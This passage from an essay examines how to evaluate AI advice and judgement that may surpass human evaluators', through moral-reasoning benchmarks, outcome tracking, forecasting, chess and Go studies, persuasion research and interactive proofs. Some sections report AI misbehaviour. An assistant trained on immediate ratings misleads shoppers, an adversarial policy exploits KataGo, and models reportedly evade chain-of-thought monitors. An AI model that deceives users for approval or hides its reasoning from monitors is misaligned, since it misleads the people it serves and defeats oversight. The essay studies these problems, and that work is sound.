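Zhu and Lazar found signs of this problem in *MoReBench*. They had 11 AI models write criteria for its scenarios, then compared these with the human ones. Across 100 cases, they found 5,748 considerations that were only in the AI lists and 2,542 that were only in the human lists, even though they had chosen cases in which the human lists seemed likely to contain the most unique points. They also found that 44 per cent of the human lists broke *MoReBench*'s requirement that criteria be general. When they rewrote those lists to meet it, the models' scores rose by an average of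 18.4 points.

More considerations don't necessarily make for better judgement, and Zhu and Lazar say that moral reasoning isn't a matter of listing as many as possible. They also used GPT-5.4 to help decide which points were unique, and GPT-5.4's own lists came out furthest ahead, which may reflect a bias towards its own work.

Another of their results raises doubts about how much such lists measure. Claude Opus 4.6's criteria covered 89 per cent of the human ones, but those of the far smaller Llama 3.1 8B covered 86 per cent. Zhu and Lazar take this as evidence that even small models have a good deal of moral knowledge. But when the models analysed the cases in their own words, Opus scored 71 per cent and Llama 54 per cent, so naming the right considerations is evidently easier than using them well.

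The best reply to the objection is that a list of criteria lets other people see what was left out. If a rater records only that she prefers refusal, nobody can tell that she overlooked a gift. If she writes down her criteria, an AI or another person can propose the missing one, and she may recognise at once that it belongs there. Comparing lists from different people is therefore a practical way to find missing criteria. It is less helpful for finding criteria that everyone weights wrongly. If everyone lists both the widow's security and her wish to help her son but gives security too much weight, the scores will be wrong even though the list looks complete.

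### Values and the principles that apply them

In the position paper *Evaluations of AI Moral Reasoning Still Miss Half of the Picture*, Kierans, Dutt and colleagues (2026) argue that tests of AI morality concentrate on a model's values and neglect its ability to apply moral norms, which they consider equally important. A test of values compares the model's judgements with those of some population. A model could do well on this test and badly on a test of norms, or the reverse. A test of norms checks whether the model can start from the principles of a moral theory, identify which facts matter and reach a conclusion that follows.

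For example, a questionnaire may show that a model gives great weight to harm, but we still wouldn't know what it would advise if the widow asked whether she could hide the loan from her other children to avoid a quarrel. A utilitarian would add up the harm to everyone and might approve of the lie, whereas a follower of Kant would probably reject it.

Kierans and colleagues identify three gaps in existing tests. No shared dataset records what each moral theory implies in particular cases. Tests that score reasoning lack a common vocabulary for judging whether a model has applied a principle correctly. Nobody has a general method for testing whether a model can pick out the morally relevant facts of a new situation, so tests cover only the facts their designers thought of. They also criticise *MoReBench* for adjusting scores for length, which they say can favour short answers that meet the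 criteria without showing much reasoning. More generally, they warn that a model can get credit for mentioning a consideration that plays no part in its decision.

They propose that experts in different ethical traditions build such datasets together, and that tests score a model's reasoning separately from its verdict. Evaluators would then have answers that are correct given a particular theory, so they could disagree about whether utilitarianism is true and still agree that an AI had misapplied it. Similarly, the debaters could agree on what followed from the raters' probabilities without accepting those probabilities.

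Experts often dispute what their own theory implies, so even an answer key that assumes a particular theory would have gaps. It would also suit some good judges better than others. For example, Cholbi's imagined adviser is always right but can't reduce her judgement to principles, so she would fail a test that required her to derive her advice from them.

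## Can later outcomes show who judged better?

An adviser who can't reduce her judgement to principles can still point to what happened to the people who took her advice. We can tell whether a weather forecaster is good because we can see whether it rains. If we could see how people's lives went after they took advice, we might have the independent check that McGrath thought moral questions lacked.

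### Evidence from the lives of the people advised

One reply to McGrath turns this idea into an argument. Suppose a neighbour advises the widow to lend her son a small sum on written terms, and she does. A year later she sleeps well, her son visits on Sundays, and he no longer phones every evening about money. Nothing else important has changed in her life. People who know her can infer from these facts, and from ordinary beliefs about money and families, that the neighbour's advice was right. If a high proportion of the people the neighbour advises do similarly well, the best explanation is that she knows what people in such situations should do.

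This inference needs some moral judgement, because somebody has to see that a mended relationship and a good night's sleep are good. But people can see that without being able to work out beforehand whether the widow should lend. Recognising a good result therefore takes less skill than recognising good advice, so the argument offers a way round the credentials problem.

The argument suits a close-knit community, where people know a lot about each other's lives. But an AI developer usually sees only the conversation and never learns whether the widow lent the money.

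Luck is one difficulty. If half of all businesses like the son's recover, about half of the widows who lend will get their money back, whether or not lending was wise. The argument accounts for this by requiring a high proportion of good results, so it needs many cases.

An evaluator also has to know how similar people fared after different advice. People tend to seek advice when things are at their worst, and many would have recovered whatever they did. Even an adviser who told everyone to drink more water could see many of them recover. Checking that nothing else changed in the widow's life doesn't solve this, because her worries might have faded by themselves.

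Finally, people may disagree about whether a result is good. Suppose the widow loses £8,000 but sees her son every week. Or suppose the AI persuades her to tell her other children about the loan, and they stop speaking to her. Her life has got worse, but she may still have been right to be honest. An elementary moral judgement can't settle either case.

Professional advisers face the same difficulties. In *Moral Expertise in Clinical Ethics*, Watson and Guidry-Grimes think that the consultants who advise hospitals on matters such as whether a relative may refuse treatment for a patient can be real experts, but that the job makes expertise hard to acquire and identify. They borrow the psychologist Robin Hogarth's distinction between "kind" learning environments, such as surgery, where feedback comes quickly and closely reflects skill, and "wicked" ones, such as policymaking, where feedback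 is missing or distorted. Clinical ethics is wicked partly because the consultant has to help decide what the treatment should aim at, so nobody can simply check whether it achieved its aim.

Some hospitals judge their ethics services by how long patients stay. Watson and Guidry-Grimes say this measure can mislead and even do harm, and they are also wary of satisfaction reports. They think useful feedback has to come regularly, at the right time and from suitable people, without favouring particular cases, and cover all the skills an ethics consultant needs. A thumbs-up from the widow a minute after she reads the AI's advice meets almost none of these conditions.

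### How long must a track record be?

Suppose a developer collects cases in which the AI and a rater gave opposite yes/no answers and later events showed who was right. If they judge equally well, the AI will be right in about half of these cases. If it is right in a larger share p, the number of cases she needs to detect this is roughly

n = [(1.645 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]².

The figure 1.645 sets a 5 per cent limit on the risk of declaring an AI better when it is only equal to the rater, and 0.84 gives her an 80 per cent chance of detecting an AI that is better. For p = 0.6, she needs about 150 disagreements. An AI equal to the rater would be right in about 75 of them, and would reach 86 less than 5 per cent of the time. An AI that is right in 60 per cent of disagreements would be right in about 90, and would reach 86 nearly 80 per cent of the time.

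She also has to collect cases where the two agree, because she can't know in advance where they will differ. The table assumes that the rater is right 80 per cent of the time and that the two make errors independently.

| AI's share of disagreements won | AI's overall accuracy | Disagreements needed | Total cases needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 55% | 83% | about 620 | about 2,040 |
| 60% | 86% | about 150 | about 530 |
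| 70% | 90% | about 37 | about 140 |

530 cases is a modest number when events settle each question within a week. A family loan may take five years to succeed or fail, and by then the developer will probably have replaced the model several times. She could test the new model on the old cases, but only if it hasn't learned from its training data how they turned out.

The cases may also depend on one another. If a recession ruins many small businesses at once, an AI that advised against lending will look right in all those cases for the same reason. Suppose 150 disagreements fall into ten groups of 15, and the AI's successes within each group have a correlation of 0.1. The 150 disagreements then provide only as much information as about 63 independent ones.

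A developer can learn faster by recording probabilities as well as recommendations. In the earlier example, the raters put the chance that a widow who refuses will later give in and lose everything at 5 per cent, while the AI put it at 30 per cent. Following 14 similar widows who refused would be a useful test. The chance that three or more of them later give in is only about 3 per cent if the raters are right, but about 84 per cent if the AI is right.

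It is much harder to learn from outcomes who judged better when the outcomes are rare disasters. Suppose the AI's estimate is that a certain kind of advice leads to suicide in 2 cases in 1,000, and the raters' estimate is 1 in 1,000. Telling these apart takes roughly 9,000 cases, and nobody could justify continuing with the advice just to collect them. A track record may therefore be least available for the judgements that matter most.

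### Forecasting competitions

Forecasting questions avoid most of these problems. Everyone answers the same questions, the organisers define in advance what will count as a yes, and the answer is usually known within months. In February 2026 Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, reported that people still outperformed AI models. It projected that AI could overtake the platform's general community by April 2026 and its selected professional forecasters by mid-2027.

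On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, with humans third and fourth. The questions included the price of Brent crude oil and whether any American state or EU country would restrict the building of data centres. Forecasters earned the most points by staying closest to the true answer for longest. One man in Texas built the winning system, and he estimated that he had spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

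A tournament's winner is usually lucky as well as skilled, so three places in the top five are better evidence than first place alone. The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best. A July 2026 analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a continually updated set of forecasting questions, is more relevant to how AI compares with the best humans. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that the institute found AI systems statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters. This could mean that they are equally good or that the test had too few questions to show a difference.

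These results still matter for evaluating an AI whose judgement is better than its evaluators', because nobody had to recognise the winning forecasts as wise when the AI made them. A rater who thought its oil price forecast absurd could have compared it with the actual price later to find out whether she was right.

But good advice also requires conditional predictions. The widow wants to know what will happen if she lends and what will happen if she doesn't. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* describes an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute in which AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts its author consulted expected gradual improvement but thought AI still trailed the best human forecasters on these questions.

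Even if a conditional forecast is accurate, the widow may not be able to learn from it what effect her loan would have. Parents may be more willing to lend when a business looks sound, so businesses that receive family loans could survive more often even if the loans make no difference. An AI could then correctly predict that a business is likely to survive if the owner's mother lends to it, but the widow would be wrong to conclude that her £10,000 would save it.

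An AI system may also win a forecasting competition through research rather than good judgement. *Tetlock Among the Machines*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, argues that AI systems generally have worse judgement than people but compensate by doing far more research. One company's system read election results in Amharic to answer a single question. If this is right, these systems could beat people on questions with plenty of public data and still misread a message from a frightened widow. But much of what people call judgement may be a substitute for research they have no time to do, in which case the difference between judgement and research matters less than it seems.

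### When the decision hides the outcome

Acting on advice often prevents anyone from seeing how the alternative would have turned out. If the widow refuses to lend her son money, nobody will find out whether he would have repaid her. Oil price forecasts don't have this problem, because people can see the actual price whatever the forecast was.

The same gap arises when American judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Courts can observe whether a released defendant returns, but nobody can observe whether a jailed one would have. A developer who tests a model only on released defendants gets a biased sample, because the judges have removed the people they considered most dangerous. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

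Jon Kleinberg and colleagues found a partial solution in a 2018 study of New York City judges. Some judges released more defendants than others, and the courts assigned cases to them almost at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict judge releases 80 of a similar 100. A model can pick the ten it rates riskiest among the lenient judge's 90, and the researcher can treat those ten as if they had been jailed. The outcomes of the remaining 80 are all known, so the researcher can compare them with the outcomes of the 80 whom the strict judge released.

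Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that following their model could reduce crime by up to 24.7 per cent without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9 per cent without increasing crime. Their main measure of crime was failure to return to court. This is evidence that a model can predict an outcome better than experienced judges, and the evidence comes from events rather than anyone's opinion of the model.

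The method depends on lenient and strict judges seeing similar defendants, and it evaluates judges by an aim they may not have fully shared. A judge who releases a risky defendant because the defendant's children have no other carer has not necessarily predicted badly. Kleinberg and colleagues recognised this problem and checked several other outcomes, including violent crime and racial disparities, but they could only check outcomes that had been recorded.

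### Knee X-rays and patients' pain

Researchers can sometimes avoid a shared blind spot by training a model on evidence from the people affected. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays show the same severity of arthritis. The extra pain may come from something outside the knee, such as stress. Or the usual grading system, which doctors developed decades ago among white British patients, may miss something in the knee.

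To distinguish between these explanations, researchers in 2021 trained a model on 25,049 X-rays to predict how much pain each patient reported, rather than the grade a radiologist would give. They then tested it on 11,320 X-rays from other patients. Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. The radiologists' grades accounted for 9 per cent of that difference, and the model's predictions accounted for 43 per cent.

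The model was therefore using features of the X-rays that the standard grades left out. The researchers checked that it wasn't just recognising patients' race and predicting pain from that. When trained on diverse sets of patients, the model explained an average of 4.9 times as much of the racial difference in pain as the grades did, but only 2.3 times as much when trained on an equally large set with no Black patients.

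The model's predictions of individual pain were weak. They explained 16 per cent of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10 per cent for the radiologists' grades. The researchers could not say which features the model used, or whether the patients it identified would benefit from surgery. A reported pain score isn't strictly a later outcome, but it provided information that the radiologists' opinions did not contain, and it exposed an error that more radiologists applying the same grades would have repeated.

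### Good lessons and what pupils learned

Better agreement with experts may not bring better results. In *Knowledge without Wisdom*, Hardy and Kim (2026) had 16 language models rate transcripts of mathematics lessons for American children in their fourth and fifth years of school. Trained experts had already rated videos of the same lessons. Each teacher also had a "value-added" score, which estimates how much more the teacher's pupils learned in a year than expected from their earlier results and circumstances.

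They checked whether a model ranked pairs of lessons in the same order as the experts did, and whether its order matched the teachers' value-added scores. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is roughly the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. If a model gets 60 per cent of pairs the right way round, τ is 0.2. A negative τ against the value-added scores means the model puts the less effective teacher first more often than not.

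The models' ratings were more like one another's than like the experts'. Ratings from models that agreed more with the experts did not track pupils' learning correspondingly better, and in many cases were more negatively related to it. Counting only the lessons on which three models agreed often made this worse.

Hardy and Kim also estimated that the choice of model and the wording of the instructions reliably accounted for only 15 per cent of the measured error. They suspect that the models share a mistaken idea of good teaching because their training data contains very few real lessons.

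However, value-added scores are a noisy test of a single lesson. They describe a teacher's whole year, while the models read only part of a lesson and couldn't see the classroom. The study is good evidence that agreement among models doesn't show that they can identify effective teaching, but weaker evidence about how well any one model judges a lesson. It also can't show whether test scores should matter most to a school, since a teacher may raise them substantially and leave children disliking mathematics.

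### What happened to people who took an AI's advice

The most direct test of practical advice is to give it to people and see how they fare. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) did this with 2,302 people in the UK in *People readily follow personal advice from AI but it does not improve their well-being*. Most talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about a problem with their health, career or relationships. A randomly chosen control group talked to it about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, the researchers asked everyone what they had done and how they felt.

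About 75 per cent of the people who discussed a problem said they had followed the AI's advice, including 62 per cent of those who rated their problem as very severe. Straight after the conversation, the people who discussed a problem felt slightly worse than the control group, who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up that difference had disappeared, but their well-being was no better than the control group's.

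People who followed advice about a personal problem improved more than those who ignored it. But in the control group, people who followed the AI's suggestions about hobbies also did better than those who ignored them, by at least as much. Without this comparison, a developer might conclude that the advice had worked. Motivated people may be more likely both to act on a suggestion and to feel better later. Luettgau and colleagues did not randomly assign people to follow the advice, so they can't separate its effect from that of motivation.

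The result doesn't show that GPT-4o gave bad advice. A conversation about a career may take longer than three weeks to improve someone's well-being, and someone who correctly decides to leave a marriage may feel worse for a year. The researchers also didn't compare the AI's advice with anyone else's. If a wise friend's advice would also have had no effect on well-being in three weeks, the trial can't show whether the AI or the friend has better judgement.

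A trial designed for that purpose would recruit people for whom the AI and a panel of raters make different recommendations, and randomly assign each person one of the two. Suppose 50 per cent of people who follow the raters' advice get a good result, compared with 60 per cent of those who follow the AI's. With the same error limits as before, the trial would need about 305 people per group if everyone followed the advice they were given. If only about three quarters did, as in the UK study, and the rest fared equally well in both groups, it would need about 540 per group. Such a trial is feasible for common, low-stakes problems, but harder to justify if either the AI or the raters judge the other's advice to be dangerous.

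### Rating advice after the consequences

Developers can also use outcomes in training by asking people to rate an answer after they know what it led to. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with a shopping assistant. A customer who needs an 8K television will give the assistant a high rating if it tells her one is available. If that was untrue, she will find out when the television arrives, after her rating has already rewarded the assistant for misleading her.

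Waiting for thousands of real purchases would be slow, and deliberately letting people suffer bad outcomes would be unethical. Liang and colleagues therefore had a language model simulate what the customer would buy and whether it met her needs. The model also played the customer and rated the assistant after learning the result. The simulation draws on facts about the product rather than the assistant's description, so exaggeration can raise the customer's hopes but can't make the product any better.

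Two hundred people then each used one of two assistants, one trained on immediate ratings and the other on ratings given with this simulated hindsight. They rated their assistant on a five-point scale before and after learning whether their purchase met the stated requirement.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
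| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True benefit to the customer | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Share who regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

The "true benefit" was −1 for an unsuitable purchase, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for a suitable purchase, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option. The two assistants were almost equally popular at first, so an ordinary approval test would not have revealed the large difference in how well they served people.

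Hindsight worked because it corrected a false belief about the product. The experimenters had told each participant what to want, so everyone agreed that a television without 8K was a bad result. Nobody has told the widow what to want, so if the loan fails but her son is grateful, two raters who see the same outcome may still rate her adviser differently.

The simulation may also share the raters' errors. If its model of the world wrongly predicts that nearly every family loan ends in default, an adviser who recommends one will be rated poorly in hindsight. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture consequences that unfold over many stages, and a loan between mother and son is likely to have many such consequences.

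Real hindsight can mislead too. People who know that a decision ended badly tend to think it was a bad decision, even if the odds were good. In the shopping experiment, participants who bought nothing got no further information, so they couldn't regret missing a suitable television. An adviser trained on ratings like these could learn to recommend refusing, because people notice a failed loan more readily than an opportunity they passed up.

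### Better results by whose measure?

Imagine that researchers overcome all these practical problems. They find several thousand widows with £60,000 and a son in difficulty, and randomly advise each to refuse, to lend £10,000 or to give £5,000. All the widows do as the researchers advise, at least at first, and five years later the averages are as follows:

| Advice | Savings left, apart from living costs | Share who see their son every month |
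| --- | --- | --- |
| Refuse | £56,000 | 40% |
| Lend £10,000 | £54,000 | 55% |
| Give £5,000 | £55,000 | 70% |

These results would correct both sides' predictions. The AI had expected refusal to cost £18,000 on average, but it cost £4,000, close to the raters' estimate of £3,000. A loan cost £6,000, when the raters had expected £8,000 and the AI £5,000. The results also show that a loan serves neither side's aims well. On average, a gift leaves the widow with more money and makes her more likely to see her son, so anyone who cares only about those two things should prefer it to a loan.

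The choice between a gift and a refusal is different because it depends on how much the widow values the money and the visits. A gift costs £1,000 more on average and raises the chance of monthly visits by 30 percentage points. Most people would probably think that worthwhile, but a widow who fears poverty, or who finds her son's visits exhausting, might reasonably refuse. A longer trial with more widows would make these figures more precise, but it wouldn't show how much a visit is worth to her.

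The researchers could ask the widows afterwards whether they were glad they had taken the advice. Their answers would reflect things the table leaves out, such as pride or resentment. But the advice may have changed what they care about. A widow who refused and lost touch with her son may have persuaded herself that he only ever wanted her money. One who gave may have come to think that saving for old age was selfish. Both could sincerely say they had received excellent advice.

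## When does reasoning that evaluators cannot follow deserve trust?

An evaluator who reads the AI's advice to give the son £5,000 has only the advice and any explanation that comes with it, because no one has run a trial on thousands of widows. If she reads the explanation several times and still can't see why a gift would be better than a loan, she may be missing something, or the explanation may be bad. Board games are useful for studying this problem because the result shows who judged a position better, regardless of what anyone thought of the moves.

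### Chess ideas that grandmasters learned

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games, and became stronger than any human player. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) searched AlphaZero for chess ideas that people didn't have and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

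The researchers compared AlphaZero's internal activity along the line of play it chose with its activity along lines it rejected. Any pattern that reliably separated the two was a candidate concept. They then tested whether an earlier version of AlphaZero that didn't know the concept could learn it from examples, which eliminated 97.6 per cent of the candidates. They discarded 27.1 per cent of the remainder because those concepts weren't clearly more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

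Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, solved puzzles based on the surviving concepts, which nobody described to them in words. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles based on the same concepts.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying the solutions | Solved afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
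| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined success rate rose from 25 to 47 per cent. They improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a square where a black pawn could attack it, then retreated to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The detour drew the pawn forward and weakened the defences around Black's king, though it looks like a waste of time. In one continuation, White could then sacrifice the queen and come out ahead, a sacrifice that would have lost if the pawn had not advanced. After seeing AlphaZero's analysis, the grandmaster called the bishop move "clever".

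The experiment counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. This is reasonable in chess, where AlphaZero's strength is beyond dispute, but a similar test would prove little about advice to widows. The evidence that the grandmasters learned is weaker, because all of them saw the solutions and there was no comparison group. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the later puzzles may have differed in difficulty, or that the players may have just learned to look for odd moves, and they call the result a proof of concept. The experiment also can't show how much of AlphaZero's skill people could learn, because the researchers only tried to teach concepts that another program had already learned.

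*Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes on the later puzzles and then chose a different one. It suggests that the players may have trusted more familiar strategies. A rater could likewise understand the argument for the gift and still mark the gift down.

### Blunders by superhuman Go programs

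Go programs provide the opposite example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent that won over 97 per cent of its games against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. It won this often even when KataGo examined enough positions per move to play much better than the best humans. Yet the opponent was so poor at Go that amateurs could beat it.

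The opponent lured KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captured the ring. A human player would have avoided this, but KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Searching more positions helped KataGo only somewhat. When it examined ten million positions per move, the opponent still won 72 per cent of 50 games. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from game records and used it without a computer to win more than 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot.

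KataGo's developers added positions of this kind to its training. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a retrained opponent still won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 version, using positions that people find easy to handle. Later programs may have fixed the problem, but a deliberate attack was needed to reveal it. Professionals had used KataGo for years to analyse their games, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none had exploited the weakness.

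KataGo's good record was therefore a reliable guide to how it would play in the positions that players normally reach, but misleading about positions an attacker could steer it into. Similarly, an AI could give good advice on thousands of ordinary family loans but fail when a son who has learned which phrases make it recommend lending dictates his mother's message to it.

How strange a decision looks tells an evaluator little unless they know how often that system's strange decisions have turned out well in that kind of case. AlphaZero's bishop move looked wrong to a grandmaster but was right, while KataGo's handling of the ring, which would have looked wrong to an amateur, was wrong. Chess and Go players can also find out whether a move was good by playing on, but nobody can test a decision about the widow's savings that way before she makes it.

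### Why being convinced is weak evidence

When the AI explains the gift again and finally convinces the evaluator, she has learned something only if a bad recommendation would have been less likely to convince her. Suppose she starts out thinking the AI is as likely to be right as wrong. If its explanations convince her 60 per cent of the time when it is right and 20 per cent of the time when it is wrong, being convinced should raise her confidence to 75 per cent. If a more eloquent AI convinces her 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 80 per cent of the time when it is wrong, being convinced should raise her confidence only to 53 per cent.

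Current systems are very persuasive. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) compared how well AI and people change minds through written conversation in four studies. AI changed attitudes more than laypeople and elite competitive debaters did. The third study included 19 professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 such conversations in their careers. They shifted people's attitudes by an average of 6.9 percentage points, and the AI shifted them by 5.9 points more (95 per cent confidence interval 4.3 to 7.5).

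The fourth study used real-money donations. The researchers then asked people about seven ways their conversation partner might have got them to give. Two involved providing information, about the issue or about what a donation would achieve. The others included stirring emotions, making people anticipate regret and leading them from small commitments to larger ones. An adviser could use any of those methods equally well for a good cause or a bad one.

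The study measured changes in attitudes and giving, not whether people's beliefs became more accurate, so it doesn't show that AI is better at promoting falsehoods than truths. An AI that persuades better because it has better evidence would deserve its influence. But an evaluator who can't follow the reasoning can't tell from her change of mind whether evidence or technique caused it.

### What a written chain of reasoning can show

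Many AI systems write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) summarises earlier research that gives reasons to doubt that this text shows how the system reached its conclusion. An explanation can be plausible but unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't describe the process that produced the answer. Chains of thought can leave out factors that biased the answer, and explanations that developers have optimised to sound plausible may mislead people.

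For example, the AI might write that a gift would spare the son embarrassment, when its answer actually depended on his mother sounding as if she wanted permission to be generous. A consistency check, rewording the message in a neutral tone to see whether the answer changes, would be better evidence than the AI's own account.

It may be getting harder to learn about a model from its written reasoning. In September 2026, OpenAI said in a safety overview that models in GPT-6 Astra's class could evade monitors that read their chains of thought. Most of the evidence came from tests where OpenAI had told the model to do so, and the company had seen no sign of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text. It also judged Astra less likely overall than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol to break safety and security restrictions. But Gizmodo quotes Astra's safety card as reporting "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought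 monitorability".

Astra uses a "looped" design, which runs its internal calculations through the same layers repeatedly, so it can do more work without writing anything down. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts were less worried about Astra's own reasoning than about the precedent. They feared other companies would take the technique further until nobody could read their models' reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged Astra's developer to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

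These monitors look for signs of misconduct, such as a plan to cheat on a test. They don't check whether the advice is good, and reasoning can be faithfully recorded and still be bad. An unfaithful explanation can also contain a sound argument. If an AI guesses a theorem and then writes a proof in which every step is valid, the theorem is true however the AI arrived at it. Faithfulness matters more in the widow's case because no proof shows that a gift is best. If the evaluator has to rely on the AI's judgement of what matters, she needs to know what actually influenced that judgement.

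### Judgement that can't be put into words

Some people argue against trying to make AI systems wise if wisdom means relying on intuitions the systems can't explain. A system that reasons from stated premises can make mistakes, but people can find the faulty premise and correct it. If a system just "sees" that the widow should give the money, there is no premise to examine. Evaluators would have to accept or reject the intuition whole, in exactly the cases where their own intuitions may be worse than the system's.

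*Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's January 2026 document on how it wants its Claude models to behave, acknowledges that good judgement adapts better to new situations than clear rules do, but "at some expense of predictability, transparency, and evaluability". It says rules make most sense when errors would be severe, when individual judgement may not be robust, or when people could exploit the lack of a firm commitment. Anthropic still generally prefers judgement, because rules fail to anticipate every situation and can do harm when followed rigidly.

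A stronger reply is that people often can't explain their good judgements either. An experienced nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse before she can say what she noticed. The grandmasters learned concepts from AlphaZero without any description of them, and Schut and colleagues suspect that words would have distorted some of these concepts, since words are tied to ideas people already have. Evaluators who rejected everything an adviser couldn't explain would also lose much human expertise.

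But hospitals have grounds for trusting the nurse. They can see whether the patients she worries about deteriorate, and she has had years of that feedback herself. Her intuitions also come from a body and a working life much like her colleagues', so her colleagues have some idea of when she is likely to be wrong. An AI's intuitions about insolvency could also earn trust by being checked against outcomes, but intuitions about how much a mother's security matters can't be checked that way, whether they are the AI's or the nurse's.

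Developers probably could not ban intuition, either. A language model's answer comes from a vast number of internal calculations, few of which correspond to anything it writes. A model that has to give explicit reasons for everything may still rely on the same intuitions and add reasons that sound right. The argument against wise AI is therefore more persuasive as a reason to limit what such systems decide unchecked than as a guide to building them.

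### How far to defer to a more reliable AI

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) examines what a person should do when an AI is more reliable than she is. One view, which Lange calls AI preemptionism, is that the AI's verdict should replace her own reasons. The argument for it is that if the AI is right more often than she is, mixing in her own opinion can only make her less accurate.

Lange objects that even a reliable AI may have missed something a doctor knows, and that its success may lead her to assume it has already considered everything. If AI systems also select much of what she reads, she may find it hard to notice when they are wrong. And if she abandons her own reasoning for a diagnosis the AI doesn't explain, she has no grounds for that diagnosis.

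He proposes that the AI's output should instead be one weighty reason among others. A user should defer to the AI by default, but reconsider or decline to defer if the question lies outside the area in which the AI has proved reliable, if there is evidence of bias or recurring errors, if a comparably reliable human or AI disagrees, or if she has reasons that the AI plausibly didn't consider.

The difference between the two views shrinks as the AI gets better. Suppose the AI answers yes/no questions correctly 95 per cent of the time, the evaluator does so 70 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, the AI is right 89 per cent of the time, and when they agree, both are right 98 per cent of the time. The evaluator's opinion should affect how confident she is, but she should give the AI's answer either way. To overrule it rationally, she would need evidence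 of her own that made her more than 95 per cent sure.

Lange's exceptions also become harder to use. If the AI is far better than any human, no human who disagrees with it is comparably reliable, and another AI may share its errors. If the evaluator knows that the son has already defaulted on two loans, she can tell the AI and ask again, as Lange suggests. If it still recommends the gift, she can no longer say that it failed to consider the defaults. The remaining exceptions concern the limits of the AI's reliability and its biases. KataGo shows why these matter, but the evaluator can't cite such a problem until someone has discovered it.

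So when the AI is much more reliable and no exception applies, Lange's rule and preemptionism lead to the same answer. Lange's best defence is that an evaluator who keeps forming her own view will be able to notice when an exception does apply. Experts who only pass on an AI's conclusions may lose that skill. This is a good reason for her to keep thinking about such cases, even if doing so rarely changes the verdict.

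All of this assumes that someone has established how reliable the AI is. Lange thinks few current systems meet his requirements, though he thinks some narrow medical imaging tools come close after rigorous clinical testing. Nobody has tested an AI's advice on family money in a comparable way.

### Checking a claim without understanding it

Sometimes an evaluator can verify an answer without following the reasoning or knowing how reliable the AI is. Computer scientists study this as interactive proofs, in which a powerful "prover" makes a claim and a much weaker "verifier" asks questions designed to expose false claims. Zhang and colleagues adapt the idea to a person questioning a language model.

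In one of their examples, an AI claims that a conference schedule contains no conflicts. The organiser doesn't need to know how the AI made the schedule. She picks one requirement at random, for example that a certain speaker must not be in two rooms at once, and checks it against fixed records. If there are 20 requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, each check has at least a 1 in 20 chance of finding a violation, however eloquently the AI defends the schedule. She repeats this until enough checks have passed, and rejects the claim as soon as one fails.

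The method gives a guarantee only under certain conditions:

- The claim must be definitely true or false, and the AI can't change it during the questioning.
- Each check must have a known minimum chance of exposing a false claim, whatever the AI answers.
- There must be a known limit on how often the person carries out a check wrongly.
- The person must have enough time and attention to complete the necessary number of checks.

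Suppose each check catches a false claim at least half the time, and the person makes a mistake in at most 5 per cent of checks. A false claim then has at most a 55 per cent chance of surviving one check, and about a 5 per cent chance of surviving five. More checks would lower this figure, but true claims can also fail, because the AI may answer a fair question badly or the person may make a mistake. If the AI answers adequately 98 per cent of the time and the person checks correctly 95 per cent of the time, a true claim has about a 70 per cent chance of surviving five checks and only a 49 per cent chance of surviving ten.

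Questions that only ask for clarification don't count as evidence. This is the method's main strength against a persuasive AI, because charm and fluency can't help the AI pass a check. The AI could still steer the conversation towards its strongest points, so some checks must follow a fixed random procedure that the conversation can't influence.

Zhang and colleagues have proved their guarantees mathematically but haven't yet tested the method with people. In their simulations, a second AI acted as the verifier. The answers it accepted without revision were more accurate than the others for some pairs of models but not all. When the researchers told the first AI to defend wrong answers, the verifier rejected most of them.

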